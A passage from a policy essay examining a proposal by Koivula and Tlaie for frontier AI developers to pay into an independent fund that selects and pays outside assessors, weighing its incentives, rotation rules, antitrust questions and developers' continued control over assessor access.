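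### A fund that chooses and pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in July 2025, leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the audit fees of large American companies. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment in its partnership with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

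An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience and good security, and keep an updated list of approved methods. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An assessor working with a single developer would have to stop working with it after a set period.

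Companies have jointly paid for their own inspection before. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now test cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will again encourage inspection by charging less for well-assessed AI. They admit that this is harder for AI, because its accidents could be global, and that it would need clear laws on who pays for damage.

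The fund would remove an assessor's most direct reason to please a developer, because the assessor could deliver a harsh report without losing a paying client. But the assessor would then depend on the fund, and might lose all its work at once if it fell out with the fund's managers. If a few large developers provided most of the money, they could also influence the managers by threatening to leave. Public or philanthropic money would weaken that threat.

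Approved methods could make assessors more alike, so the fund should set aside part of its budget for unusual methods. Rotating assessors limits friendships and dependence, but Anthropic found that testers who worked on a system for longer discovered more complex flaws. Staggering departures so that a new team overlaps with an experienced one would preserve some of the experienced team's knowledge.

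Competition law is less of an obstacle here than for the consortium, because the developers would share a cost without necessarily agreeing on prices. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help with antitrust concerns about rivals pooling money. The managers would also need to stop developers from learning each other's plans through the assessments.

The greater weakness is that the developer would still control access, even though the fund controlled the money. A developer could pay its contribution and then give the chosen assessor only five days, a narrow scope and a short list of approved employees. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access, but paying into the fund doesn't guarantee it. To prevent this, developers would have to agree on minimum access when they joined, before they knew which assessor the fund would send.
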